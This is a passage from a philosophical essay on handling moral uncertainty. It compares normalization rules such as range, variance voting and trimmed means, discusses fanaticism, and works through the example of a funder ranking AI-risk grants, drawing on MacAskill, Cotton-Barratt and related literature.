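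The Borda Rule, which may seem simpler, uses only ranks. An option earns a point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above. MacAskill and colleagues object that this discards information. In their example, two theories are equally likely, and options A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0 on the first and 0, 90 and 100 on the second. B is nearly the best on both, but all three options tie under the Borda Rule. The range rule rescales the second theory's scores to 0, 9 and 10, and B wins easily.

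*Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (Sepielli, 2013) calls Lockhart's rule arbitrary because we could just as well equalize the gap between the best option and the average one. The economist Amartya Sen had already made a similar point about people's preferences, using a rule that amounts to equalizing the gap between the average option and the worst.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add three more candidate measures of spread. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation, so equalizing one equalizes the other. The mean absolute deviation from the median is the average distance of the scores from the middle score. The mean absolute difference is the average gap between two options' scores across all pairs. If a theory gives every option the same score, all these rules leave its scores unchanged,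 since it cannot affect the choice.

For the funder's four options (None, Spare, Restrict and Improve), the measures come out as follows.

| Measure of spread | Extinction definition | Disempowerment definition | Potential definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 6 | 10 | 8.9 |
| Standard deviation | 2.60 | 4.33 | 3.19 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.53 |
| Mean absolute difference | 3.67 | 5.00 | 4.65 |

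### The funder's ranking under each rule

Variance voting rescales each column to the same variance and then applies MEC. The gains under the extinction definition are 0, 6, 4 and 0, with a mean of 2.5. The squared distances from the mean are 6.25, 12.25, 2.25 and 6.25, which average 6.75, so the standard deviation is √6.75, or about 2.60. Dividing the column by 2.60 gives it a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the mean from each score as well would produce z-scores, but would not change the order of the totals.

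| Option | Extinction ÷ 2.60 | Disempowerment ÷ 4.33 | Potential ÷ 3.19 | Total with credences 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spare | 2.31 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Restrict | 1.54 | 2.31 | −1.38 | 0.64 |
| Improve | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.56 |

Spare comes first, whereas Restrict led when the funder simply assumed that a point was worth the same in every column. The other rules all favour Restrict. (Totals in the next table are comparable only within a row.)

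| Rule | Spare | Restrict | Improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 1.98 | 2.74 | 1.80 |
| Range | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Variance | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.79 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

Range and variance disagree because they weight the potential column differently. The disempowerment scores are 10 for Restrict and 0 for everything else, and both rules make a disempowerment point worth 0.6 of an extinction point (6/10 under range and 2.60/4.33 under variance). The potential scores are −4.4, 0, 1.2 and 4.5. The range rule depends only on the highest and lowest of these, and makes a potential point worth 0.67 of an extinction point. The variance rule also uses the two middle scores, which reduce the spread relative to the range, so it makes a potential point worth 0.82. Spare overtakes Restrict when a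 potential point is worth about 0.71 of an extinction point, because Restrict scores so badly under the potential definition.

The all-or-nothing column does explain why the two rules without squaring favour Restrict. Squaring gives extra weight to a lone large score, so Restrict's 10 raises the standard deviation more than it raises the average gap, and variance voting shrinks the column more than the other two rules do. A disempowerment point is worth 0.73 of an extinction point under the mean absolute difference, and a full extinction point under the mean absolute deviation from the median.

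None of these rules contains information about how bad extinction or disempowerment is, so the funder needs a reason to prefer one of them.

### Equal say

The proposed reason is the principle of equal say, which holds that views with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues motivate it with Hedden's pair of theories, total and average utilitarianism. If we scale the two theories to match in worlds with only one person, the total view determines nearly every decision in our world of billions, even for someone who thinks the average view much more likely. If we scale them to match in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, the average view determines nearly every decision.

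Equal say counts against the rules that use the gap between the average and one extreme. Suppose one theory scores nine options at 10 and one at 0, while a second reverses the scores, with nine options at 0 and one at 10. Neither theory seems to deserve more influence. But the gap between the best option and the average is 1 on the first theory and 9 on the second, so equalizing that gap makes a point on the first theory count nine times as much as a point on the second. Sen's alternative has the opposite bias. Range, variance and the two absolute measures all treat the two theories alike.

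The range rule has trouble with a different contrast, between bipolar and outlier theories. On a bipolar theory, options cluster at two levels. For example, violating rights might be wrong and everything else fine, with hardly any degrees in between. On an outlier theory, most options are about equally good, but a few are extremely good and a few extremely bad.

Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a bounded form of utilitarianism, on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under the range rule, one lie is as bad on the absolutist view as a drop from the top to the bottom of the utilitarian scale. If her family has four people, saving them covers roughly 4 parts in 20 billion of that scale. So she must tell the truth, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out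 that this would hold even if her credence in the absolutist view were only 0.000001%.

Normalizing by variance reduces the imbalance. If half of all options get the top score under a bipolar theory and half get the bottom score, the theory's standard deviation is half its range. If an outlier theory puts 1% of options at each extreme and the rest in the middle, its standard deviation is about 7% of its range. Setting the two standard deviations equal makes the outlier theory's range about seven times as large as the bipolar theory's.

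Variance voting does not always limit the influence of an absolutist view, though. If only one option in 10,000 involves a lie, the standard deviation of the view's scores is 1% of their range, and a single lie counts for 100 standard deviations. Giving every view equal variance therefore leaves this one with no influence on most choices and a great deal on the few where lying is possible. The same happens with the disempowerment column when only one project on a long list affects human control.

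### Two arguments for variance

Examples like these count against some rules but do not settle the choice between variance and the two absolute measures, so Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give two more formal arguments.

The geometric argument starts from the fact that a theory has no influence on the choice if it scores every option the same. We can therefore measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being all equal. With four options, a column of scores is a point in four-dimensional space. The extinction column is the point (0, 6, 4, 0), and the nearest point with four equal coordinates is (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5). By Pythagoras, the distance between them is √27, or about 5.20, which is twice the standard deviation of 2.60. The distance is twice the standard deviation for any column of four scores, so two columns with equal distances also have equal variances.

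This argument depends on using straight-line distance. If we add up the absolute gaps instead, the same argument supports the mean absolute deviation from the median. If we count only the largest gap, it supports the range. Unlike these two measures, straight-line distance treats every direction in the space alike, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit it is not obviously the correct choice.

The other argument uses voting power, which is the chance that one person's vote decides an election if all the ways the others could vote are equally likely. Here credence takes the place of votes. If we do not yet know how our credence will divide among theories, and we add a tiny amount to one of them, this will occasionally change the decision from option B to option A. The chance of that is proportional to the gap between A and B on that theory, since a bigger gap can overturn a bigger lead. Giving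 every theory the same chance of changing a decision therefore means equalizing the average gap, which is the mean absolute difference.

But some decisions matter more than others. A utilitarian cares much less about winning a decision about a pinprick than one about a million deaths. So we should multiply the chance of tipping a decision by how much better the new choice is on that theory. Both factors are proportional to the gap between the two options' scores, so their product is proportional to the squared gap. Equalizing the average squared gap between pairs of options is equivalent to equalizing the variance.

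The proof assumes that we start with no idea which options will do well overall, and that the presence of one option in a decision doesn't make any other option more or less likely to be there. Funding rounds don't fit these assumptions, because a foundation that receives one proposal for a ban will probably receive several, while its rivals receive none. Variance still has a better claim than the other rules, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find that both arguments support it, while at most one supports each of the others.

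### Can we be unfair to a theory?

Sepielli objects to giving theories equal say because theories, unlike people, have no interests that we could unfairly ignore. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, we should represent it that way, even if the theory then hardly affects the outcome. The complaint that a theory has unfairly been given too low a credence is about the evidence.

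MacAskill and colleagues accept this as an objection to using equal say to find out how theories truly compare. They reply that where theories really are incomparable, there is no fact about which has the higher stakes, so equal say has nothing to misrepresent. Equal say is meant to avoid building a bias into the method, so that someone who is very confident in a theory will not generally get advice that is terrible by that theory's standards. The earlier paper's three authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on true comparisons.

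The reply works only where the views really are incomparable. The extinction and potential definitions can probably both use a human life as their unit of value, so rescaling them separately would discard a comparison the funder has good reason to believe. MacAskill and colleagues describe one natural procedure: combine the comparable views by ordinary MEC, then use variance voting between the result and the remaining views.

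Suppose a point is worth the same under the extinction and potential definitions. Their combined credence is 0.65, and the weighted average of their scores is 3.05 for Spare, −1.17 for Restrict, 2.77 for Improve and 0 for None. These averages have a standard deviation of 1.80. Variance voting between them and the disempowerment scores gives totals of 1.10 for Spare, 1.00 for Improve and 0.39 for Restrict. Spare is still first, but Restrict has dropped from a close second to a distant third.

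Part of that drop is suspicious, because Restrict gains 4 points under one of the combined definitions and loses 4.4 under the other, so the disagreement largely cancels. The combined column then has less spread than either of its parts, and rescaling magnifies what remains. MacAskill and colleagues describe a related problem in which one view, with credence 4/9, only ranks the options, putting A first, B second and C third. Two other views, whose scores can be compared with each other, score the options 20, 10 and 0 (credence 2/9) and 0, 10 and 20 (credence 3/9). Combining these two puts C slightly ahead and gives that result a weight of 5/9, so C wins, even though views with two thirds of the credence put A first. A funder should therefore compute the ranking with and without combining the definitions. Spare wins both ways here, which is somewhat reassuring.

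### How the list of options changes the winner

The funder now considers a fifth option, *Race*, which speeds up AI development whatever the risk. It lowers the chances of a flourishing human future and of a mediocre one by 5 percentage points each, and raises the chance that nothing of value is left by 10. Its gains are −10 under the extinction and disempowerment definitions and −5.5 under the potential definition. It is the worst option under all three definitions, so nobody who held any of them would choose it.

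Adding Race to the list nevertheless changes the recommendation from Spare to Improve. Removing Restrict from the original list, for example because no government will agree to it, has the same effect. If the funder lists Improve as three separate grants with identical scores, the recommendation changes to Restrict.

| Options on the list | Standard deviations (extinction, disempowerment, potential) | Spare | Restrict | Improve |
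|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, Spare, Restrict, Improve | 2.60, 4.33, 3.19 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Race added | 5.51, 6.32, 3.68 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Restrict removed | 2.83, 0, 1.90 | 0.78 | n/a | 0.95 |
| Improve listed three times | 2.43, 3.73, 3.26 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

Adding Race more than doubles the spread of the extinction column, because no other option makes extinction more likely. The potential column already contained a bad option, Restrict at −4.4, so its spread grows by only about 15%. Rescaling then shrinks the extinction scores much more than the potential scores, and Spare loses most of its advantage. Switching to another measure of spread does not help, because all four rules rank Improve first when Race is on the list.

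Deleting any option that does worse than another under every definition before measuring the spread is a fragile remedy, as Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. If we give even slight credence to a view that favours the terrible option, it no longer loses under every view, so we have to put it back. The funder might well have 1% credence in a pro-extinctionist view, and we would then have to put Race back.

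MacAskill and colleagues offer a better solution to the problem of identical grants. They assign each option a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and use these weights to calculate the mean and variance. If Improve has a weight of 1/4 and the funder divides it into three grants, each grant gets 1/12 and the result is the same as before the division. Weights could also limit the influence of Race. If the other four options share the remaining weight equally, Race changes the winner only when its weight is above about 6%, whereas equal weights for all five options would give it 20%. But someone has to decide how much weight a reckless project deserves, and the ranking depends on that decision.

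### A cycle

Comparing projects two at a time creates a worse problem. Each definition then has only one gap between scores, and every rule of this kind rescales that gap to the same size, so the ranking depends on the credences and not on the original size of the gaps.

- Spare beats Restrict by 0.65 to 0.35, because it scores higher under the extinction and potential definitions.
- Restrict beats Improve by 0.60 to 0.40, because it scores higher under the extinction and disempowerment definitions.
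- Improve beats Spare by 0.40 to 0.25, because it scores higher under the potential definition and the two tie under the disempowerment definition.

A funder using this method would trade Spare for Improve, Improve for Restrict, and Restrict for Spare. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any rule that measures the spread over only the available options can lead to such a cycle. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson raises a related objection about sequences of choices. This objection also applies to acting only on the most probable definition.

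Pairwise rescaling also discards the size of the score difference under each definition. Suppose one grant scores 5 points more than another under the extinction definition, 0.01 points less under the disempowerment definition, and the same under the potential definition. The second grant wins by 0.35 to 0.25, although its 0.01-point advantage is barely detectable.

### Normalizing over every decision

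The usual reply to these failures is to measure the spread over all the decisions one might face, which philosophers call broad normalization, rather than over the current options, which they call narrow normalization. Broad normalization gives each definition a fixed scale, so a new option cannot change the exchange rate between definitions, and cycles cannot arise. If the funder fixed the standard deviations at 2.60, 4.33 and 3.19, Spare would beat both Restrict and Improve, and Restrict would beat Improve, with or without Race among the options.

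Broad normalization also allows a decision to matter more on one view than on another. Whether to tell a small lie, for example, may matter a great deal to a Kantian and very little to a utilitarian. Narrow normalization would give both views the same spread of scores even if the only decision were whether to tell the lie.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would average the variance over every set of options the decision-maker might face, weighting each set by its probability. They take these probabilities from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the one held before any evidence. Current probabilities would be easier to know, but they change with everything we learn and every choice we make, and the scale would change with them.

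The drawback is that hardly anyone could carry out the calculation. To place Restrict on such a scale, the funder would have to know roughly how it compares with everything else a funder could conceivably do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing which choice is correct, and that a usable procedure is a separate matter. That is a reasonable position for a theory, but a funder with a deadline still needs a procedure they can use.

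Two of the same authors reach the opposite conclusion in *Moral Uncertainty*, where MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version, partly because people can use it. They deny that its shifting scale is inconsistent. A disempowerment point is worth 0.6 of an extinction point on the original list and 0.87 once Race is added, which would be a contradiction if these numbers measured how the definitions really compare. The numbers can vary from one decision to the next if they are a device for reaching a decision when no comparison exists.

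MacAskill and colleagues are less sure about what happens when options are removed. A plausible principle, Contraction Consistency, requires the best option to remain the best when other options are removed, and the funder violates it by switching from Spare to Improve once Restrict is unavailable. One defence of the principle is that people with cyclical preferences could be led to pay for each exchange until they end up where they started, only poorer. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that such people can necessarily be exploited this way. A second defence is that violations give voters a reason to misreport their preferences. They answer that a theory's ranking is not a report that the theory could falsify.

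The people who use the theory can, however. A programme officer who favours Improve could move it to the top of the funder's list by proposing Race, without misstating a single score. This seems a strong reason for an organization not to measure the spread over whatever proposals are under consideration.

As a compromise, the funder could draw up a reference list in advance, such as the kinds of project it expects to consider over the next ten years, and calculate the standard deviations once from that list. This prevents cycles and makes manipulation harder, but the scale is still just as arbitrary because it now depends on what is on the list. If the list consists of the original four options, Spare will come first in every later decision that includes all four, whereas if the list also includes Race, Improve will come first in those decisions. The funder should try several reasonable lists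 and trust the ranking only as far as the results agree.

### Tests with reinforcement learning

Ecoffet and Lehman turned variance voting into a working algorithm. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to get a high score, and built small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In these worlds, a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it hits one. The utilitarian scores depend only on the number of people harmed, and the deontological scores depend only on harm that the agent causes.

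For each theory, the program learns to estimate how well every possible move will turn out in the long run. It rescales each theory's estimates by their standard deviation, weights them by the credence in that theory, and makes the move with the highest total. Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over the situations the program encounters, so their method is closer to broad than to narrow normalization.

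In the basic problem, multiplying the deontological scores by 10 changed what plain MEC recommended but had no effect on variance voting. The more people were in the trolley's path, the less credence in utilitarianism the agent needed to divert the trolley. In a version with a third option, pushing a large man onto the track, variance voting often chose a compromise that was neither theory's first choice. A rival method, in which the theories spend a limited budget of votes, did not respond to the stakes in the basic problem and almost never chose a compromise.

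Making decisions in sequence caused one difficulty. In another version, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. A standard learning method often produced an agent that told the lie and then did not push, which is bad on both theories. The utilitarian estimate was calculated as if utilitarianism would also determine the next move, but deontology outweighed it. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by calculating each estimate as if the compromise would continue. A funder could make the same mistake by scoring a first grant under the potential definition as if that definition would also decide every later grant.

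They also reproduced the problem with Race by adding a "doomsday" action that scored −300 on the utilitarian view and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose doomsday, but in many cases it let the trolley run on when it would have diverted it without the added action. A simplified calculation, with five people in the trolley's path and the variance taken over just the three actions, shows why. On the utilitarian view, diverting the trolley is better by 4 points, or 0.03 of the standard deviation of 140. On the deontological view, it is worse by 1 point, or 0.22 of the standard deviation of 4.5. Diverting the trolley then requires about 89% credence in utilitarianism, compared with 50% when doomsday is not available. Averaging over situations did not prevent the change in their experiments, presumably because the agent could trigger doomsday in every episode. For the same reason,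 a broad scale will not protect the funder if reckless projects like Race are common among the decisions it covers.

These were toy worlds with invented scores, and Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once. Later work on building moral uncertainty into machines includes *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), which proposes combining models based on different ethical theories and discusses MEC as one way to do it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) and *Accounting for Context* (2026), on value alignment, both cite the trolley experiments.

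## Checking whether one definition overrides the others

Fanaticism occurs when a decision is dominated by a view that has tiny credence but on which the stakes are enormous. MEC allows this because large enough stakes can make up for any credence above zero. Expected value under factual uncertainty has the same feature. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, objects that it can favour research that will almost certainly achieve nothing over a sure way to save a moderate number of lives. Greaves and MacAskill care a great deal about the far future, but they count fanaticism among the strongest objections to strong longtermism, according to a *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. Strong longtermism is roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most in our decisions.

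### How the potential definition takes over

The potential definition is prone to fanaticism because the loss it describes may include every life that could ever exist. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill in the *Better Futures* collection, estimates that we could affect 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources a civilization puts to good use, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

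Suppose the funder moves one percentage point of credence from the disempowerment definition to a version of the potential definition with stakes 1,000 times larger. The credences are now 0.25 for the extinction definition, 0.34 for the disempowerment definition, 0.40 for the ordinary potential definition and 0.01 for the high-stakes version. The totals change as follows on the shared-anchor scale, which sets the gap between the flourishing future and the empty world to 1 on each of the original definitions.

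| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spare | 1.98 | 1.98 + 0.01 × 1,200 = 13.98 |
| Restrict | 2.74 | 2.64 − 0.01 × 4,400 = −41.36 |
| Improve | 1.80 | 1.80 + 0.01 × 4,500 = 46.80 |

Giving the high-stakes version one percentage point of credence drops Restrict from first place to well below doing nothing. Much less credence would cost Restrict first place, since Improve overtakes it once the high-stakes version's credence reaches about 1 in 9,500. If the stakes were another ten times larger, about a tenth of that credence would be enough.

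Some people will see nothing wrong with the result at a credence of 1%, since we buy insurance against less likely losses and one point of MEC is that stakes should matter. The result is harder to defend at 1 in 9,500, because the choice of project would then depend on whether someone's credence in a moral view is 1 in 9,000 or 1 in 90,000, and hardly anyone can tell which it is.

### Accepting the result

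One response is to fund Improve and accept this as part of taking stakes seriously. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends preferring a lottery with a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives to saving one life for certain, even though the lottery will probably turn out worse.

The best reason to take this seriously is that the alternatives are also bad. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every theory of how to value risky prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Suppose the funder can achieve some good for certain, and can swap this for ten times as much good at 99.9% of the probability. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 20,000 swaps, the prize is unimaginably large, but the chance of getting it is about 1 in 500 million. On a reckless theory, the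 funder should make every swap. On a timid theory, the funder should stop at some point, giving up a vast gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On a non-transitive theory, every swap is an improvement, but the starting point is still better than the end.

MacAskill and colleagues do not recommend simply accepting fanatical verdicts. They mainly reply that fanaticism is also a problem under factual uncertainty, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. They admit that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution, and Baker doubts that one for factual uncertainty would simply carry over to MEC. Even if the reply works, it shows only that the problem is not unique to MEC, and the funder still has no advice. A funder who accepts the fanatical result lets the ranking depend on how large the future could be and how likely it is that all of it counts, which are probably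 the two numbers they know least about.

### Infinite stakes

Acceptance fails completely if the stakes are infinite on some view. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten people by telling a lie that mildly harms someone else. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, which favours the lie, but has 1% credence in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. If "absolutely wrong" means a score of minus infinity, MEC forbids the lie, however small that credence is. But Doug should also have a little credence in a view on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten people die, so both options have some chance of being infinitely wrong. Once he also allows some chance that each is infinitely right, the expected choiceworthiness of both options is undefined. The funder would have the same problem if they had any credence in the view that handing power to machines is absolutely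 wrong.

The book suggests two solutions. One is to treat absolutist views as only ranking the options and combine them using the Borda Rule, so that they can't have infinite stakes. The other is to suppose that utilitarianism and absolutism agree on how bad a lie is, instead of on how good it is to save a life. The lives Doug could save would then matter infinitely more on utilitarianism than on absolutism, and he should lie as long as his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

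To try the second repair with finite stakes, suppose the funder moves another percentage point of credence from the ordinary disempowerment definition to a version of it with stakes 1,000 times larger. Restrict then totals 58.5 and Improve 46.8, so Restrict is back in first place. Neither extreme view now decides the ranking alone, but the ordinary definitions, with 98% of the credence, still have almost no influence. The funder has to choose between Restrict and Improve by comparing two credences of about 1%.

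### Limiting how much value there can be

A third response is to deny that the stakes can be so large. On a bounded view, the value of the future approaches a ceiling, so more galaxies eventually make little difference. This avoids some strange conclusions of linear views. For example, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system.

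The funder would need a fairly low ceiling to keep Restrict ahead of Improve. With one point of credence in the high-stakes version, that version's stakes would have to be less than about 9.4 times those of the ordinary one.

The ceiling may not help at all if it applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably vast and may contain many alien civilizations, so humanity's contribution would be a tiny part of the total. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so the view would be almost linear for all the differences we could make.

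The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. But such a view can rank one option above another that offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value. It must also specify how to combine good and bad things. If it applies a separate ceiling to each, a civilization spread over 10²² stars could miss most of its possible value because of a single star system's worth of bad things. If it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, adding one pleasant solar system to a future with a million galaxies of bad things, exactly balanced by good ones, makes that future mostly great.

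MacAskill and colleagues add that views on which value has a ceiling make decisions depend oddly on the past. If the ceiling covers all value that has ever existed, how much good the funder can do depends on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. None of this proves that value has no ceiling, but a funder should not assume a ceiling merely because it gives a more comfortable ranking.

### Uncertainty about whether value has a ceiling

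A funder who finds bounded views plausible will probably keep some credence in unbounded ones, and so still has to put the views on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three utilitarian views with equal credence: one with no limits on value, one with only a ceiling, and one with both a ceiling and a floor. They compare a safer option with a more ambitious one. The safer option gives a 90% chance of a utopia limited to our solar system, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The more ambitious option gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

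If we set the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future equal across all three views, the safer option is much better. The ambitious option is far worse than extinction, because on the view with only a ceiling, the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good. If we give the views equal variance over a fixed distribution of outcomes, the safer option is only slightly better. A third approach compares the views in pairs. Suffering seems to be equally bad on the unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling, and the best futures seem to be equally good on the two bounded views. Together, these comparisons give the unbounded view the largest stakes, and the ambitious option is much better.

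Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first approach because of what it implies about discoveries in astronomy. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. If we fix the value of the best feasible future at 1, this discovery should have cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it had been, even in decisions whose effects had not changed, which does seem absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that the unbounded view should have the larger influence in choices among options better than extinction, on both the most plausible statistical approach and the most plausible alternative to it.

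They also mention a way to resist this conclusion. Suppose representatives of each view could bargain before anyone knew what the world was like. The unbounded view's representative would want most of its influence in worlds where people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. It would give up influence in our world in exchange, so the unbounded view should have little influence on the funder's grants.

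### Ignoring small credences

The funder could leave out any view whose credence falls below some cut-off. Jacob Ross suggested that it may be irrational to have more than an infinitesimal credence in a fanatical view. MacAskill and colleagues reply that credence 0 means being certain that no evidence could change your mind, yet we can easily imagine such evidence, since all our intellectual peers might accept the view after long reflection. An infinitesimal credence also seems overconfident when thoughtful philosophers have held views of this kind.

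A funder could keep an honest credence in the high-stakes version and still exclude it by ignoring every view below a credence cut-off. The cut-off would have to be above 1%, and a funder who applied it to factual claims too would ignore a 1% chance of human extinction. The result also depends on how finely the funder divides the views. If the funder split the ordinary potential definition into 50 variants with a credence of 0.8% each, a 1% cut-off would remove all of them, although together they have 40% of the credence.

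### Rescaling the high-stakes view

Variance voting gives every column of scores the same spread, which cancels the factor of 1,000. The high-stakes version then has the same rescaled scores as the ordinary potential definition, so adding it only raises the credence behind those scores from 0.40 to 0.41. Spare ranks first with 0.73, followed by Restrict with 0.60 and Improve with 0.58. Spare also ranked first before the funder considered the high-stakes version.

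Rescaling prevents the funder from taking account of a real difference in stakes. It also stops protecting against one definition overriding the others if the funder combines the extinction and potential definitions first, as their common unit would justify. The high-stakes version then dominates the combined scores. After rescaling, Improve totals 0.94, Spare 0.28 and Restrict −0.11, so a view with 1% credence again determines the winner. Baker argues that normalization fails to remedy fanaticism.

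### Trimmed averages and medians

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* defines a group of views as dominant if removing all the other views would leave the ranking unchanged, even though those other views would produce a different ranking by themselves. A method is fanatical at a given level of credence, say 10%, if, for any options and any original views, we can add views with a total credence of at most 10% that become dominant. The paper proves that MEC is fanatical at every level, however low.

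It proposes two replacements, the first of which is the trimmed mean. For each option, this method discards the views that give the highest and lowest scores, up to a chosen share of credence at each end, and then takes the weighted sum of the rest. With a share of 10%, the funder discards the high-stakes version for all three projects, because its scores are always the most extreme. Restrict then totals 2.64, Spare 1.98 and Improve 1.80. The method prevents any group of views with a total credence of up to 10% from overriding the others. A larger group could still do so.

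The highest median rule goes further and ranks options by their middle score, weighted by credence. It is not fanatical at any level below 50%. Restrict has a median of 4, Spare 1.2 and Improve 0, so Restrict comes first again. But Improve now ties with doing nothing, even though it is the best project on a definition with 40% of the credence. Restrict's median would still be 4 even if its score on that definition were minus one million. The paper acknowledges this insensitivity to stakes and suggests moderate trimming as a compromise.

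Unlike MEC, both methods also need a common zero, because they compare the levels of scores from different definitions. If we add 7 to every score under the ordinary potential definition, Spare's median rises to 6, above Restrict's 4. The funder can set doing nothing at zero on every definition, but would then have to defend that assumption too.

*Accounting for Context*, a later formal paper, lets the credence in a theory vary from one action to another. One of its rules caps that credence at the level of the weakest relevant feature of the context. A funder could use this to reduce the weight of an extreme view where it seems out of place, though the paper does not present it as a cure for fanaticism. Doing so would be risky, because an option can lose even when every view prefers it. Suppose one view scores option A at 10 and option B at 9, and a second view scores them at 2 and 1. If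 the credences in the two views are 0.1 and 0.9 when we assess A, but 0.9 and 0.1 when we assess B, then B wins with a total of 8.2 to A's 2.8.

### Replacing or abandoning the scores

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, would score an option by how much we would want it if a view were true, instead of by how valuable it is according to that view. The funder might want Improve more if the high-stakes version were true, but probably not 1,000 times more. These scores may also be easier to compare across views than choiceworthiness, because they all measure the strength of one person's desires.

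This suits most people, who balance morality against their own interests. But Makins allows that a person's desires might exactly match the view's scores, and for that person the high-stakes version would still dominate. A funder spending money for other people's benefit arguably ought to have desires close to those scores. A foundation with several board members also has no single set of desires to use.

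The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) recommends setting the formulas aside when they lead to paradox, since people managed without them for most of history. That is reasonable as a last resort, but a funder who drops MEC only when they dislike the answer is no longer using it to rank anything. They should at least decide in advance what counts as a breakdown.

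### Views that refuse to compare

A view can also disrupt the ranking by holding that some options can't be compared, even if it doesn't claim high stakes. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish mild from radical incomparability. A mild view might hold that becoming an excellent clarinettist is neither better than, worse than nor equal to becoming an excellent philosopher, but that becoming an outstanding clarinettist is better than becoming a mediocre philosopher. We can fill in such a view's missing comparisons in every way consistent with its existing comparisons, and rank one option above another only if it has the higher total every time. This leaves some pairs unranked, but usually not many.

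Radical views allow no trade-offs between certain values, and the resulting gaps in their rankings can spread to the overall ranking. Suppose someone has 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a view that never compares one person's wellbeing with another's. They can save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. One way to complete the second view gives preventing the headache a score of a trillion and saving the lives a score of 1. Preventing the headache then has the higher total, so the rule cannot rank saving the lives above it.

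MacAskill and colleagues respond that a view with so few comparisons of its own gives us no reason to compare its scores with those of utilitarianism, so we should use variance voting between the two. The completed view can then no longer assign a score of a trillion, and saving the lives ranks highest under every completion.

The same remedy works for the funder. Suppose they move one point of credence from the disempowerment definition to a view that ranks one project above another only if it is at least as good under all three definitions and better under at least one. This view doesn't rank Spare, Restrict and Improve against each other. Without rescaling, each of the three comes first under some completion. With variance voting, the new view can change the gap between any two projects by at most about 0.03. Before we count that view, Spare leads Restrict by 0.11 and Improve by 0.16,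 so Spare stays first under every completion.

Tarsney objects that this can treat views as having less in common than they do. For example, a view on which pleasure and beauty are both valuable but incomparable seems to give pleasure the same value as hedonism does. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that anyone who accepts this objection could rescale pleasure and beauty to equal variance within the first view, then compare that view directly with hedonism using the value both give to pleasure.

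### Removing one view at a time

Whichever response the funder prefers, they can test for fanaticism by removing each view in turn, scaling up the remaining credences proportionally so that they add up to 1, and recomputing the ranking. The table shows which project comes first in each case.

| View removed | First on the shared-anchor scale | First under variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| None | Improve | Spare |
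| Extinction (0.25) | Improve | Improve |
| Disempowerment (0.34) | Improve | Spare |
| Potential, ordinary (0.40) | Improve | Restrict |
| Potential, high-stakes (0.01) | Restrict | Spare |

On the shared-anchor scale, deleting any one of the three main definitions doesn't change the winner, but deleting the view with 1% credence does. Under variance voting, the winner depends on the extinction definition and the ordinary potential definition. This is not a problem, since we should expect views with 25% and 40% of the credence to affect the result.

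A low-credence view can change which intervention ranks first without overriding the other views. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* gives the case of two equally probable views that disagree by equal amounts, where a third view with 1% credence reasonably breaks the tie. The funder should check how close the result is without the low-credence view. In this example, Restrict then leads Improve by 2.64 to 1.80, so the high-stakes version reverses a clear lead rather than breaking a tie.

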